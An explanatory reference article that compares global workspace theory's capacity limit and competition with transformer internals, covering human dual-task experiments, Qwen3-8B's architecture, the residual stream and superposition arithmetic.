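# Limited capacity, competition and bottlenecks in transformer computation

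## Workspace theory and the parts of a transformer

Global workspace theory, which comes from psychology and neuroscience, seeks to explain why people can report and reason about only a small part of what their brains are doing. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it wins a competition for a small shared store that many specialist processes can read at once. Training may have produced something similar in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, although nobody designed them to contain a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models made by the AI company Anthropic have a small, privileged set of internal representations that the models can put into words, adjust on instruction and use in reasoning. They do not claim to have found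 everything the theory describes in the brain. For instance, they saw some competition for entry to this set but could not tell whether it resembles the abrupt competition that neuroscientists describe. This leaves a large gap, because the theory defines a workspace partly by its limited capacity and the competition for it.

### Specialists, a small stage and a broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out workspace theory in a 1988 book. University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) collects some central passages, in which Baars compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. In his theory, the brain consists of many unconscious specialists working in parallel, with no executive assigning their tasks. One recognises faces, for example, and another turns sound into words. They exchange results through the workspace. They compete or cooperate for access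 to it, and whichever gets in can broadcast its message to all the others able to understand it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, gives an everyday example. When someone recalls the name "Zhuangzi", it becomes available to many processes, so the person can say it aloud, type it, picture the man, or use it to help decipher a scrawled note.

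Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, describe the workspace as a fleeting memory and illustrate this with IDA, a working software agent that assigned sailors to new tours of duty. Several of IDA's processing cycles could overlap in time, but they had to pass one at a time through the workspace, which Baars and Franklin call a serial "bottleneck".

The neuronal version of the theory relates it to brain anatomy. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, distinguish two computational spaces. The first consists of specialised processors with mostly short- and medium-range connections. The second consists of neurons with long axons that link distant regions of the cortex, and five kinds of processor connect to it: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.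 Workspace neurons also send signals back down that amplify the input from some processors and suppress the input from others. The specialised processors can hold several representations at once, but the workspace can hold only one at a time because it is so heavily interconnected.

Their computer simulation demonstrates the mechanism on the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour. The simulated network read the word easily, using direct connections from word to response without the workspace. Naming the ink colour was harder because the network kept responding to the word instead. After a run of errors and about 30 trials of searching, the workspace units settled into a stable pattern that boosted the colour units and suppressed the word units.

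Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache developed the idea into a general framework in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), which treats attention as a precondition of consciousness. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) call the moment of entry into the workspace ignition. They define it as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the rest. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, still teaches that a single coalition of processors feeds the workspace at any given moment. Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's all-or-nothing entry with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that contents have more or less "fame in the brain", reaching some processes and missing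 others. The disagreement is relevant to transformers because their internal operations are mostly graded.

All of these claims concern access. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) defines access as availability for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Researchers can test these claims in a machine without deciding whether access brings experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state with such access.

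### One token through the machine

The arithmetic here uses Qwen3-8B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters. By late 2026 it is neither large nor new, but it is a convenient example because all 36 layers have the same parts and every figure is public. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the numbers of layers and heads, Qwen's published configuration file gives the remaining widths, and the model card for the base version gives the parameter count.

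| Part of Qwen3-8B | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers | 36 |
| Residual-stream width | 4,096 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 |
| Size of each head | 128 |
| Hidden width of each MLP | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary | 151,936 |
| Parameters | 8.2 billion |

The technical report lists 151,669 vocabulary entries in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, while the configuration provides for 151,936. The model's tables therefore have 267 rows with no corresponding token. Later calculations use the larger number because the network computes that many scores.

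Suppose a model has to continue the text "The keys to the cabinet", where each word is one token. The grammatical continuation is "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". We will follow the last position, "cabinet".

**Embedding.** The model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry and 4,096 numbers per row. Each of the five positions has its own residual stream, and the row for "cabinet" becomes the starting value of the stream at that position. At the start, a stream encodes little beyond its token's identity, so nothing at "cabinet" yet reflects the earlier plural noun.

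**Residual stream.** Each layer contains two sub-layers, attention and then a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. Both take a copy of the stream, compute something from it and add the result back:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

A 36-layer transformer makes 72 additions, two per layer, to the residual stream, a single vector of fixed width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate through it. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays until another writes something that cancels it. A late layer can therefore use a signal from an early one without the layers between having to pass it on.

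The normalisation step, written "norm" in those two lines, divides the copy by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a learned weight. The stream itself keeps its original size. A sub-layer therefore responds to the proportions within the vector and very little to its overall length. If one component grows while the others stay the same, the others shrink in the copy that the sub-layer receives.

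**Attention.** This is the only step in which one position takes in information from another. Each head computes three kinds of vector from the normalised streams, each 128 numbers long: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key to get a score,

score(j) = q · k(j) / √128

and then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

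share(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σ exp(score(i))

The head's result is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. A further matrix maps that result back to 4,096 numbers, and the head adds them to the stream at "cabinet". A head whose query at "cabinet" matches the key of a plural subject would put most of its weight on "keys" and bring over the information that the subject is plural. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the values separately determine what it carries across.

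The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own shares, and the layer adds their outputs. With 32 heads in each of 36 layers, Qwen3-8B computes 1,152 sets of shares for every token. To save memory, each group of four query heads uses the same keys and values, which is why the table lists only eight key-value heads. The model also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a score can reflect how far apart two tokens are.

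The second sub-layer, the **MLP**, processes each position separately. It expands the normalised stream from 4,096 numbers to two sets of 12,288, uses one set to scale the other up or down, and maps the product back to 4,096. With three matrices of 4,096 by 12,288 in each of 36 layers, the MLPs hold about 5.4 billion of Qwen3-8B's 6.95 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Some other Qwen3 models replace the MLP with 128 smaller networks per layer and a router that activates eight of them for each token.

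After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get 151,936 scores. A softmax turns these into probabilities. The software that runs the model picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "are", the network looks up the row for "are" in the embedding table and the process begins again at a sixth position. The software does not feed the probabilities of the other tokens, such as "is", back into the network.

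**Key-value cache.** The model does not need to recompute the first five positions to process the sixth. Their keys and values cannot change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) puts the cache's size for Qwen3-8B at 73,728 numbers per token (2 for a key and a value × 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers per head), which is 18 times the width of the residual stream. At two bytes per number, a text of 32,768 tokens, the longest that the base model's card allows, fills about 4.8 gigabytes.

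Qwen3-8B is no longer typical of its family in this respect. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the newer Qwen3.8-27B, in which only 16 of 64 layers use the full attention described above. The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas full attention stores a separate entry for every token. Any argument that relies on the cache's large capacity is weaker for models built this way.

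### Two directions of travel

Information in a transformer moves along two axes. It moves up through the layers at each position, which in Qwen3-8B always takes 36 steps, however easy or hard the next word is to predict. It also moves along the sequence through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the brain separates these two processes less cleanly, because the same recurrent loops refine the current percept and maintain earlier context.

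Within a forward pass, information can move to later positions and higher layers, but not to lower layers. A head in layer 20 at the "are" position reads keys and values that layer 20 computed at "cabinet", and those depend only on what layers 1 to 19 had written there. If the network computes something about the cabinet in layer 30, later positions can fetch it only from layer 31 onwards, which leaves five or six layers to use it. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest counting the writing and rereading of tokens as part of how a model extends its thinking, although this severely narrows the information passed on each time.

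A transformer with full attention can use the cached keys and values of any token still in its context, however long ago it processed that token, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Content that loses out at one position may therefore still be available at the next.

Some parts of this transformer have limited capacity. The residual stream has a fixed width of 4,096 dimensions, although superposition loosens that limit by packing in more features than there are dimensions. Within an attention head, a position can gain a larger share of attention only if others lose some. At the output, one token is chosen from 151,936 scored candidates. Other parts have much more room. The model computes over a thousand attention patterns per token, and its cache grows with every token. A bottleneck also matters little if the same information can take another route. Applying workspace theory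 therefore requires finding where in the model many contents could compete for few places.

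## What the theory requires of a capacity limit and a competition

Workspace theory needs a limit on capacity because it is meant to explain, among other things, why people fail to notice so much. Without the limit, the theory would predict that people can report everything their senses have worked out. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the specialist processes can together handle an effectively unlimited amount of information, while the workspace can handle only a little at a time. Most results therefore have to stay out of the workspace, and something has to select which ones enter.

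### Missed targets and late responses

The attentional blink is a failure to see the second of two targets shown in quick succession. For example, a person watches a rapid stream of letters and then reports the numbers that appeared in it. People often miss a second number that follows the first within about half a second, although they tend to catch one that comes immediately after the first. FORRT's *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original 1992 study and rates its outcome as mixed. The replication found a blink of similar size and duration, but its results differed in overall accuracy, timing and how well people did when the second target came immediately after the first.

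Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate on a continuous scale how visible the second target was. Participants mostly did not give intermediate ratings. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all. Lecture slides by Dehaene (2026) show electrical recordings from a follow-up experiment. The brain's responses to seen and unseen targets were the same at 96 and 180 milliseconds, diverged at about 270, and were all-or-none in the late responses at 436 and 576.

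In the psychological refractory period, people notice the second signal but respond to it late. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, measured this delay in 26 people who had learned two tasks. In one task, they moved their eyes to a different place for each of eight sounds. In the other, they pressed with a different finger for each of eight colours, so the two tasks used different senses and different parts of the body. When the two signals came 1,500 milliseconds apart, the second response took 1,072 milliseconds on average, about as long as when people did one task alone. When the signals came 300 milliseconds apart, the second response took 1,607 milliseconds, while the first slowed by only 32 milliseconds.

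Yue and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains about five times a second and trained a classifier to identify from the activity which of the eight pairings a person was working on. Sensory areas processed the two tasks largely in parallel, but in a network of frontal and parietal regions the second task's signal peaked about 700 milliseconds later than when people performed only one task.

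Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, explain such delays by dividing a task into perception, decision and response. Perception and response can overlap with another task, but only one decision can run at a time. If the second decision is already waiting for the first to finish, showing the second signal 100 milliseconds earlier does not make that decision start sooner, so the response time measured from that signal grows by 100 milliseconds. Response time plotted against the gap between the signals should therefore have a slope of −1 at short gaps and flatten out once the second decision no longer has to wait.

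Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, found a slope of −1.03 between gaps of 100 and 200 milliseconds, and of −0.13 between 400 and 900. They mainly wanted to find out whether the same queue also produces the attentional blink. Participants heard a high or low tone while letters appeared at ten a second. They had to press one button for the pitch of the tone and then another for a Y or a Z among the letters. With identical stimuli, they responded late to the letter on some trials and not at all on others. Misses were more common after a slow response to the tone, at every gap except the longest.

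Magnetic recordings from ten of the participants showed which brain responses differed between trials where the person responded late to the letter and trials where they missed it. Responses about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter, mainly in visual, temporal and parietal areas, came on time in both cases. Responses at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, the later of them with strong frontal activity, came late when the person responded late and almost vanished when the person missed the letter. Marti and colleagues conclude that the letter leaves a trace in a sensory buffer, which fades until the decision about the tone is finished. On their account, the person responds late if enough of the trace remains by then, and misses the letter if too little does.

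They also argue that the two tasks did not simply share a divisible resource, because the late responses to the letter started later but kept their normal duration. If the tasks had shared such a resource, each would have had less of it, and these responses should have lasted longer.

The sample was small, and the brain analysis included only people prone to the effect. It left out six of the 18 participants with usable responses because they missed the letter on fewer than 10% of trials at the shortest gap. The behavioural results held in all 18. Marti and colleagues also counted a missing button press as a missed letter, although someone might see a letter and forget it before responding. They concede that this possibility is almost impossible to refute, but they cite an earlier experiment in which people who did respond to the second signal misjudged when it had appeared, placing it near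 the end of the first decision. That error fits late access better than early access followed by forgetting.

Other results count against a single bottleneck for all the senses. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* reports a strong blink between two sounds 100 milliseconds apart but no significant blink between a sound and an image. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on the blink across senses have given conflicting results, and that switching between tasks may have lengthened the wait in their own design. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* divides the blink into parts with different origins in the brain. Yue and colleagues found the refractory period with a sound and a colour, which is firmer evidence than the blink for a limit that the senses share.

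The stages are also disputed. *The Dual-Task Cost Is Due to Neural Interferences* argues that sensory and decision areas gather evidence jointly, so the brain has no clear boundary between perception and decision. It also argues that models with a queue need to explain where the waiting information is stored. The fading buffer is one answer to the storage problem. The first objection is stronger, since Yue and colleagues themselves found that motor areas helped choose the response as well as carry it out. But a limit on how many decisions can run at once does not require each stage to have its own area of cortex.

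Inattentional blindness occurs without a second target. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes between basketball players in a film, and many fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) attribute both inattentional blindness and the refractory period to a workspace that can attend to only one representation at a time.

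### What a narrow stage might be for

The limit found in people could serve a purpose or be a by-product of how neurons connect. Workspace theorists give several reasons to think it serves a purpose.

Processes that act on a shared message need that message to be consistent. If vision sent out two incompatible interpretations of the same scene, memory might store one while speech reported the other. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people usually see the two in alternation, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this as a sign that the workspace selects among conflicting inputs to keep its representation of the world coherent. This is a good argument for competition between contents that contradict each other, but a weaker one for a small store, because a face and the name that goes with it can enter together without conflict. Size still matters a little, because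 consistency becomes harder to maintain as the store grows. Seven items form 21 pairs that could clash, while ten thousand form about 50 million, although a system need not check every pair.

A narrow stage also helps when one step of thinking depends on the last. Suppose someone has to add 17 and 25 and then halve the result. The process that does the halving has to receive 42, rather than 17 or 25. If the workspace holds only one content at a time, 42 is the only number available to that process. A large store could also deliver the right number by using labels or addresses, as computer memory does. Chaining steps therefore requires some way of choosing the next input, and a limit of one is the simplest way but not the only one.

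The third reason is that actions can conflict. A driver cannot turn left and right at the same junction, and Dehaene and colleagues, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote on this point, argue that any animal or autonomous AI system must settle on one course of action. But people can move their eyes and press a key at the same moment, so a conflict between actions cannot explain why the second response came half a second late in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues favour the explanation that a general-purpose learner cannot run two arbitrary tasks at once. If one circuit can link any sound or colour to any response, the signals from two tasks running through it together could easily get mixed up. On this view, the limit results from flexibility, and a flexible artificial system might avoid it if it had a better way to keep signals apart.

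### How the condition reads for a machine

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Patrick Butlin and colleagues, turns workspace theory into four indicators to look for in AI systems, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. First, a system should have specialised modules that can work in parallel. Second, it should have a "limited capacity workspace, entailing a bottleneck in information flow", and a mechanism for selective attention. Third, it should make the workspace's contents available to all modules. Fourth, its attention should depend on its current state, so that it can use the workspace to consult one module after another in a complex task.

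Butlin and colleagues require the workspace to have less capacity than all the modules feeding it combined, which is a relative limit with no maximum number of items. They expect practical benefits from this, because a bottleneck forces a system to learn compact representations that combine several senses, and a shared workspace uses fewer resources than direct communication between every pair of modules. With 100 modules, direct links would take 9,900 one-way channels, whereas a hub needs 200. They mention transformers as an example of the pairwise arrangement. The saving comes mainly from having a hub, although a small hub also reduces the resources needed for broadcasting, since every module has to receive whatever the hub holds.

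Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose their own four conditions. The relevant one is that the representations that modules produce "compete for entry through an information bottleneck into a workspace module". Both bottom-up and top-down attention must affect which representations enter. Bottom-up attention depends on the modules, as when a loud bang captures someone's attention. Top-down attention depends on what the workspace already contains, as when someone looking for their keys notices small metal objects. The other conditions require parallel modules, a workspace that maintains and manipulates its contents, and a broadcast back to "sufficiently many" modules. This broadcast condition is weaker than the one Butlin and colleagues set.

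Two other lists that they review, by VanRullen and Kanai and by Juliani and colleagues, do not include a capacity limit but still require attention to select among inputs. The researchers therefore agree that a workspace needs selection, although they disagree about whether it needs limited capacity.

### Five tests

The tests in the table are this reference's own checklist, not a published standard. They combine the conditions for machines with the experiments on people, and they separate properties that usually occur together in humans but might not in a machine.

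| Test | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | The stage carries fewer contents than the processes feeding it supply | Everything supplied gets through |
| Rivalry | When one content enters, another becomes less likely to enter or enters more weakly | Contents enter independently |
| Sharp selection | Contents mostly end up either in or out | Strength inside the stage rises smoothly with strength of input |
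| Broadcast for winners only | Many processes can use what gets in, and few can use what does not | Losing contents reach the same users by a bypass |
| Control by current goals | A change of task changes what gets in, even if the input stays the same | The same content wins whatever the task |

In the human example of scarcity, people's sensory areas handled a sound and a colour together, while the frontal and parietal network took one task after the other. A stage could have limited capacity without rivalry if it always discarded the same kind of detail, as a black-and-white camera discards colour. No content would then lose its place because another had gained one. The evidence for rivalry in people is that they missed more letters when the preceding tone kept them busy for longer. Slagter, Johnstone and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Competition for Conscious Representation across Time*,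 report that theories of the attentional blink generally agree that the stimuli compete but disagree about the mechanism.

The visibility ratings collected by Sergent and Dehaene illustrate sharp selection, though their conclusion is disputed. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, contrasts it with the view that perception varies along a continuum of clarity, and compares different ways of asking people what they saw. Averages can also hide sharp selection, because a content that enters at full strength on half of all trials and stays out on the rest has the same mean as one that enters at half strength every time. Researchers testing for sharp selection therefore have to look at the distribution of single trials, where an all-or-none process produces two clusters.

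Missed letters illustrate broadcast for winners only. In the recordings by Marti and colleagues, the brain's response at about 270 milliseconds still differed slightly between a missed target and an ordinary letter. Some process had picked out the Y or Z as relevant, yet the strong late activity in frontal cortex did not follow and the person did not press anything. Losing contents can be processed further than this. Marti and colleagues cite experiments in which words that people missed still produced the N400, a brain response related to meaning. This processing may be weaker for losing contents, however. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes an experiment in which the N400 to a word was weaker and later when the word closely followed a tone. The test is whether a losing content becomes available for many different uses, and it would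 be too strict if it required the content to leave no trace.

The gorilla film demonstrates control by current goals. Viewers are much more likely to miss the same figure in the same scene when they are counting passes. Marti and colleagues found a related effect in the brain. When participants only had to listen to the tone, the response at about 100 milliseconds was as large as when they had to judge its pitch, but later activity in frontal and parietal areas was much weaker. Those participants presumably still heard the tone, so the recordings show more clearly that goals change how far a signal spreads than that goals keep it out of awareness.

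Some of the tests are better supported as requirements than others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that coherent action or efficient processing requires the sudden neural ignition behind sharp selection, and Dennett's graded version of the theory does not require it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject any fixed limit on how much a workspace can hold. On their account, a system that failed only the test for sharp selection could still have a workspace, but a system without competition could not.

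### Is the limit essential?

Even for humans, the size of the limit depends on what one counts. Dehaene and Naccache say that the workspace holds one representation at a time and that human working memory typically has three or four slots. These figures are compatible if working memory can hold items that are not currently in the workspace. For example, someone can keep four digits in memory and bring just one into the workspace to add to another number. Mashour and colleagues similarly distinguish attended items, which can trigger further steps of thought, from silent ones, which the brain only stores.

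It is difficult to measure whether people can attend to only one place at a time. According to the review *Visual attention*, studies have often concluded that people cannot divide attention between two places, but the debate continues, partly because averaging over trials can make attention that goes to one place at a time look divided.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that several active concepts may be facets of a single object or scene, so one "item" may contain a great deal. A red bicycle against a wall could count as one item or five, and a researcher who counts active directions in a neural network could easily overestimate the number of items.

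Some theorists believe that people constantly experience far more than they attend to, including things like the feel of their shoes. Schwitzgebel notes that all of this would be unlikely to fit in a small workspace. If these theorists are right, the theory has a problem as an account of experience, but there would still be a limit on what people can report and use.

The strongest evidence that the limit is more than a habit comes from studies of practice and incentives. In an experiment that Marti and colleagues describe, people completed over 10,000 trials of a task with two signals, and their decisions became faster but still happened one at a time. Other studies of practice have found the opposite, so the question remains open. Yue and colleagues report that people handle two tasks one at a time even when doing both together would be more efficient and experimenters pay them to do so.

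None of this shows that other kinds of system need the limit. In the 1998 neuronal model, the limit comes from dense connections among workspace neurons, which allow only one stable pattern. A machine with separate memory locations doesn't have this problem. Schwitzgebel argues more broadly that even if workspace theory held for every vertebrate, researchers would have little reason to extend it to all possible minds. Octopuses, whose nervous systems spread through their bodies, process much of their information without reliably bringing it together in a shared centre. His argument concerns consciousness, but it applies equally to a capacity limit observed only in brains.

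Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the capacity limit with a thought experiment in which a person's working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They think the person would become "superconscious", aware of vastly more, and would certainly not stop being conscious. The intuition is plausible, and it counts against any rule that a workspace must be small in absolute terms. It counts much less against the condition that Butlin and colleagues wrote, because ten thousand items may still be far fewer than a brain's specialist processes produce, in which case the expanded memory would remain a bottleneck.

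In one existing design for AI agents, the software stores every observation, belief and plan in a single text file called the memory stream, and a language model consults selected entries. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini liken this file to a global workspace, but they do not find it plausible that these agents are conscious by the theory's standards, partly because everything enters the file without competing. Their proposed replacement has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, plus a function that periodically admits at most 50 representations to the workspace. Ten places go to the most salient perceptions. Beliefs, desires and plans compete for the other 40 according to their importance, relevance and recency. The proposal limits how many representations can enter at a time but does not specify how many the workspace can hold.

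An open-ended store would still keep growing. After 200 rounds of 50 new entries it could hold ten thousand items, and any process that used it would need a way to find the few that mattered for the next step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding a function that discards low-scoring contents, and they show that it could also cap the store at 50. If nothing is discarded, the competition happens when the store is read instead of when contents enter it. A transformer's key-value cache works roughly this way, since any selection happens when the attention heads read from it. Anyone looking for a bottleneck there has to examine what the heads read as well as what the cache stores.

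## The width of the residual stream and superposition

The residual stream is the obvious first place to look for a limited-capacity stage, because all the layers communicate through it. Its width is fixed, but whether that makes it a bottleneck depends on how much information the layers write to it and what happens when they write too much.

### Crowding in the shared vector

Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They expect demand for these dimensions to be very high, because a model has many more places to compute things than dimensions for passing the results on. Their example is a 50-layer transformer in which each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many neurons above read from the stream. In Qwen3-8B, where each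 MLP is three times as wide as the stream, the ratio at the halfway point is 54 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call vectors that carry information between larger sets of neurons in this way "bottleneck activations", mainly to warn that they will be hard to interpret.

Some components may free up space in the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they cancel a signal by reading it and writing back its negative. Some attention heads that attend mostly to the current token appear to do the same. This could be routine memory management, or these components might delete information only in certain circumstances. The stream also starts out fairly empty, because token embeddings in large models mostly use a small fraction of its dimensions.

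Some evidence suggests that models benefit from a larger residual stream. *Residual Matrix Transformers* replaces the stream's vector with a matrix, which lets designers enlarge the stream without enlarging the rest of the model. Performance improved as the stream grew. The redesigned model also needed 58% fewer arithmetic operations and 41% fewer training tokens than a standard transformer to reach the same prediction error, although some of that gain may come from the new way of storing information. The result gives no sign that a narrow stream helps a transformer, although workspace theorists argue that a limited-capacity workspace can be useful.

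The theory defines a bottleneck as a stage that carries less than the stages feeding it, so high demand alone does not make the stream a bottleneck. The embedding that starts the stream has 4,096 numbers, and so does the copy that each sub-layer receives. The 32 heads in an attention layer together produce 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. Each MLP does end by reducing 12,288 numbers to 4,096, but it computed all 12,288 from the stream's 4,096, so they contain no information about the text that the stream lacked. The matrix that reduces them is also fixed after training, so, like the black-and-white camera, it discards the same kind of detail whatever the text is about.

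Layers add their results to the residual stream, so new content can enter without old content leaving first. There is also one stream per position, whereas the theory describes one stage for the whole system. For a 1,000-token prompt, Qwen3-8B has 1,000 streams, or about 4.1 million numbers at each layer.

### The case for the stream as a workspace

In their 2023 report, Butlin and colleagues considered the residual stream as a possible workspace. In the argument they examine, the attention and feed-forward layers are the modules. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it and read from it, which would give it limited capacity. Later attention heads can use its contents to influence processing at other positions, which would count as global broadcast. Each layer's contribution also depends on the stream's existing contents, so someone might argue that transformers have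 state-dependent attention as well.

Butlin and colleagues doubt that the residual stream's width is a bottleneck, because the system's input has the same width. Their more fundamental objection is that transformers are not recurrent. A layer's output affects only the layers above it, so no module can send information to the stream and then receive information back. If each module belongs to a particular layer, the stream cannot broadcast to all of them, because the lower ones have already run. If modules extend across layers, nothing distinguishes them from the stream. They conclude that there is only a "relatively weak case" that language models built on transformers have any of the four workspace indicators.

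The objection about recurrence is strongest for a single forward pass, since over a longer text each sampled token is fed back into the first layer. The objection about width seems right, but it compares numbers of dimensions, and with superposition the residual stream can represent many more features than it has dimensions.

The same report describes two ways to limit a workspace's capacity. The simpler is to give it few dimensions. The other is to use a recurrent network with attractors, which are stable states that the network's activity settles into. Many starting points lead to the same attractor, so the network has to end up in one or another. Having few dimensions makes contents harder to tell apart but does not force a choice between them. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and adding vectors together does not produce attractors.

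Butlin and colleagues think the Perceiver architecture comes closer to meeting the indicators, because it was designed around a single small space that repeatedly takes in selected information from its inputs, but they still find no global broadcast in it. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers questions whether an AI system would need a small workspace. He suggests that people need a selective clearing-house to avoid overloading their brains, while a high-capacity system could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems directly. The residual stream looks more like the high-capacity system, since every later layer can read all of it.

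### How features share dimensions

If every feature needed a dimension to itself, the stream could represent at most 4,096 of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when features share dimensions instead. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

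x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a learned offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss gave errors on some features more weight than errors on others.

In one experiment, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the network represented the five most important and ignored the rest. When features were active less often, it represented more than five by giving them directions that were not all at right angles to each other. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five, however rarely the features were active.

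Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. When one feature is active, it changes the readout of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own. For example, five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one is active at full strength, the readouts are about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readouts, and a slightly negative offset can remove the 0.31 as well. These corrections work well when only one feature is active, but interference from several active features can add up, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

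In the smallest example, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Their readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Each readout recovers its feature exactly when that feature is active alone. If the features have values 0.9 and 0.4, the readouts are 0.5 and 0. This resembles a winner-take-all competition, except that both readouts are 0 when both features are fully active. Training also fixes which features share a dimension, and sharing is worthwhile only if the two rarely occur together.

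Elhage, Hume and colleagues also found sudden transitions. Small changes in a feature's importance or rarity could move it from being ignored to sharing a dimension, or from sharing one to having its own. These jumps occur between networks trained under different conditions, so they are not ignition, which happens within a finished network as it processes one stimulus. The researchers also caution that it is very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks.

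### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the stream at one position can represent a million features. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector, and k features are active, all at strength 1. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction, and treats the feature as present if the result is above one half.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles. Their dot product averages zero and typically differs from it by 1/√4096, or 1/64. An active feature therefore adds 1 to its own readout and moves every other readout up or down by about 0.016. When k features are active, these small contributions partly cancel because their signs are random, so their total grows with the square root of k:

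noise ≈ √(k/4096)

With 37 active features, the noise is typically about 0.095. For an absent feature to look present, its noise has to exceed 0.5, more than five times the typical size. The chance of this is about 7 in 100 million for any one feature. With a million features to read, there is about a 7% chance that at least one will be misread.

| Active features | Typical noise on a readout | Expected false alarms in a million readouts |
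|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 11,800 |

The figure of 37 comes from a standard approximation. The largest of m random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) times the typical size, or 5.3 times for a million draws. Setting 5.3 × √(k/4096) equal to one half gives a k of about 37. With a billion possible features instead of a million, the limit would fall only to about 25, while doubling the stream's width would double the limit. The stream can therefore represent a very large number of features, provided that few are active at once.

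Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for this kind of readout. If no other noise is present, interference stays below ε in every readout with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where d is the width and m the number of possible features. For our example, with ε at one half and a 5% chance of failure, this guarantees 29 active features. The guarantee is lower than 37 partly because it uses a more cautious inequality, which also covers features of different strengths. Vompa compared the bell-curve estimate with simulations of up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The two agreed closely when failures were rare. Our example is larger than anything in those simulations, but it uses the same approximation.

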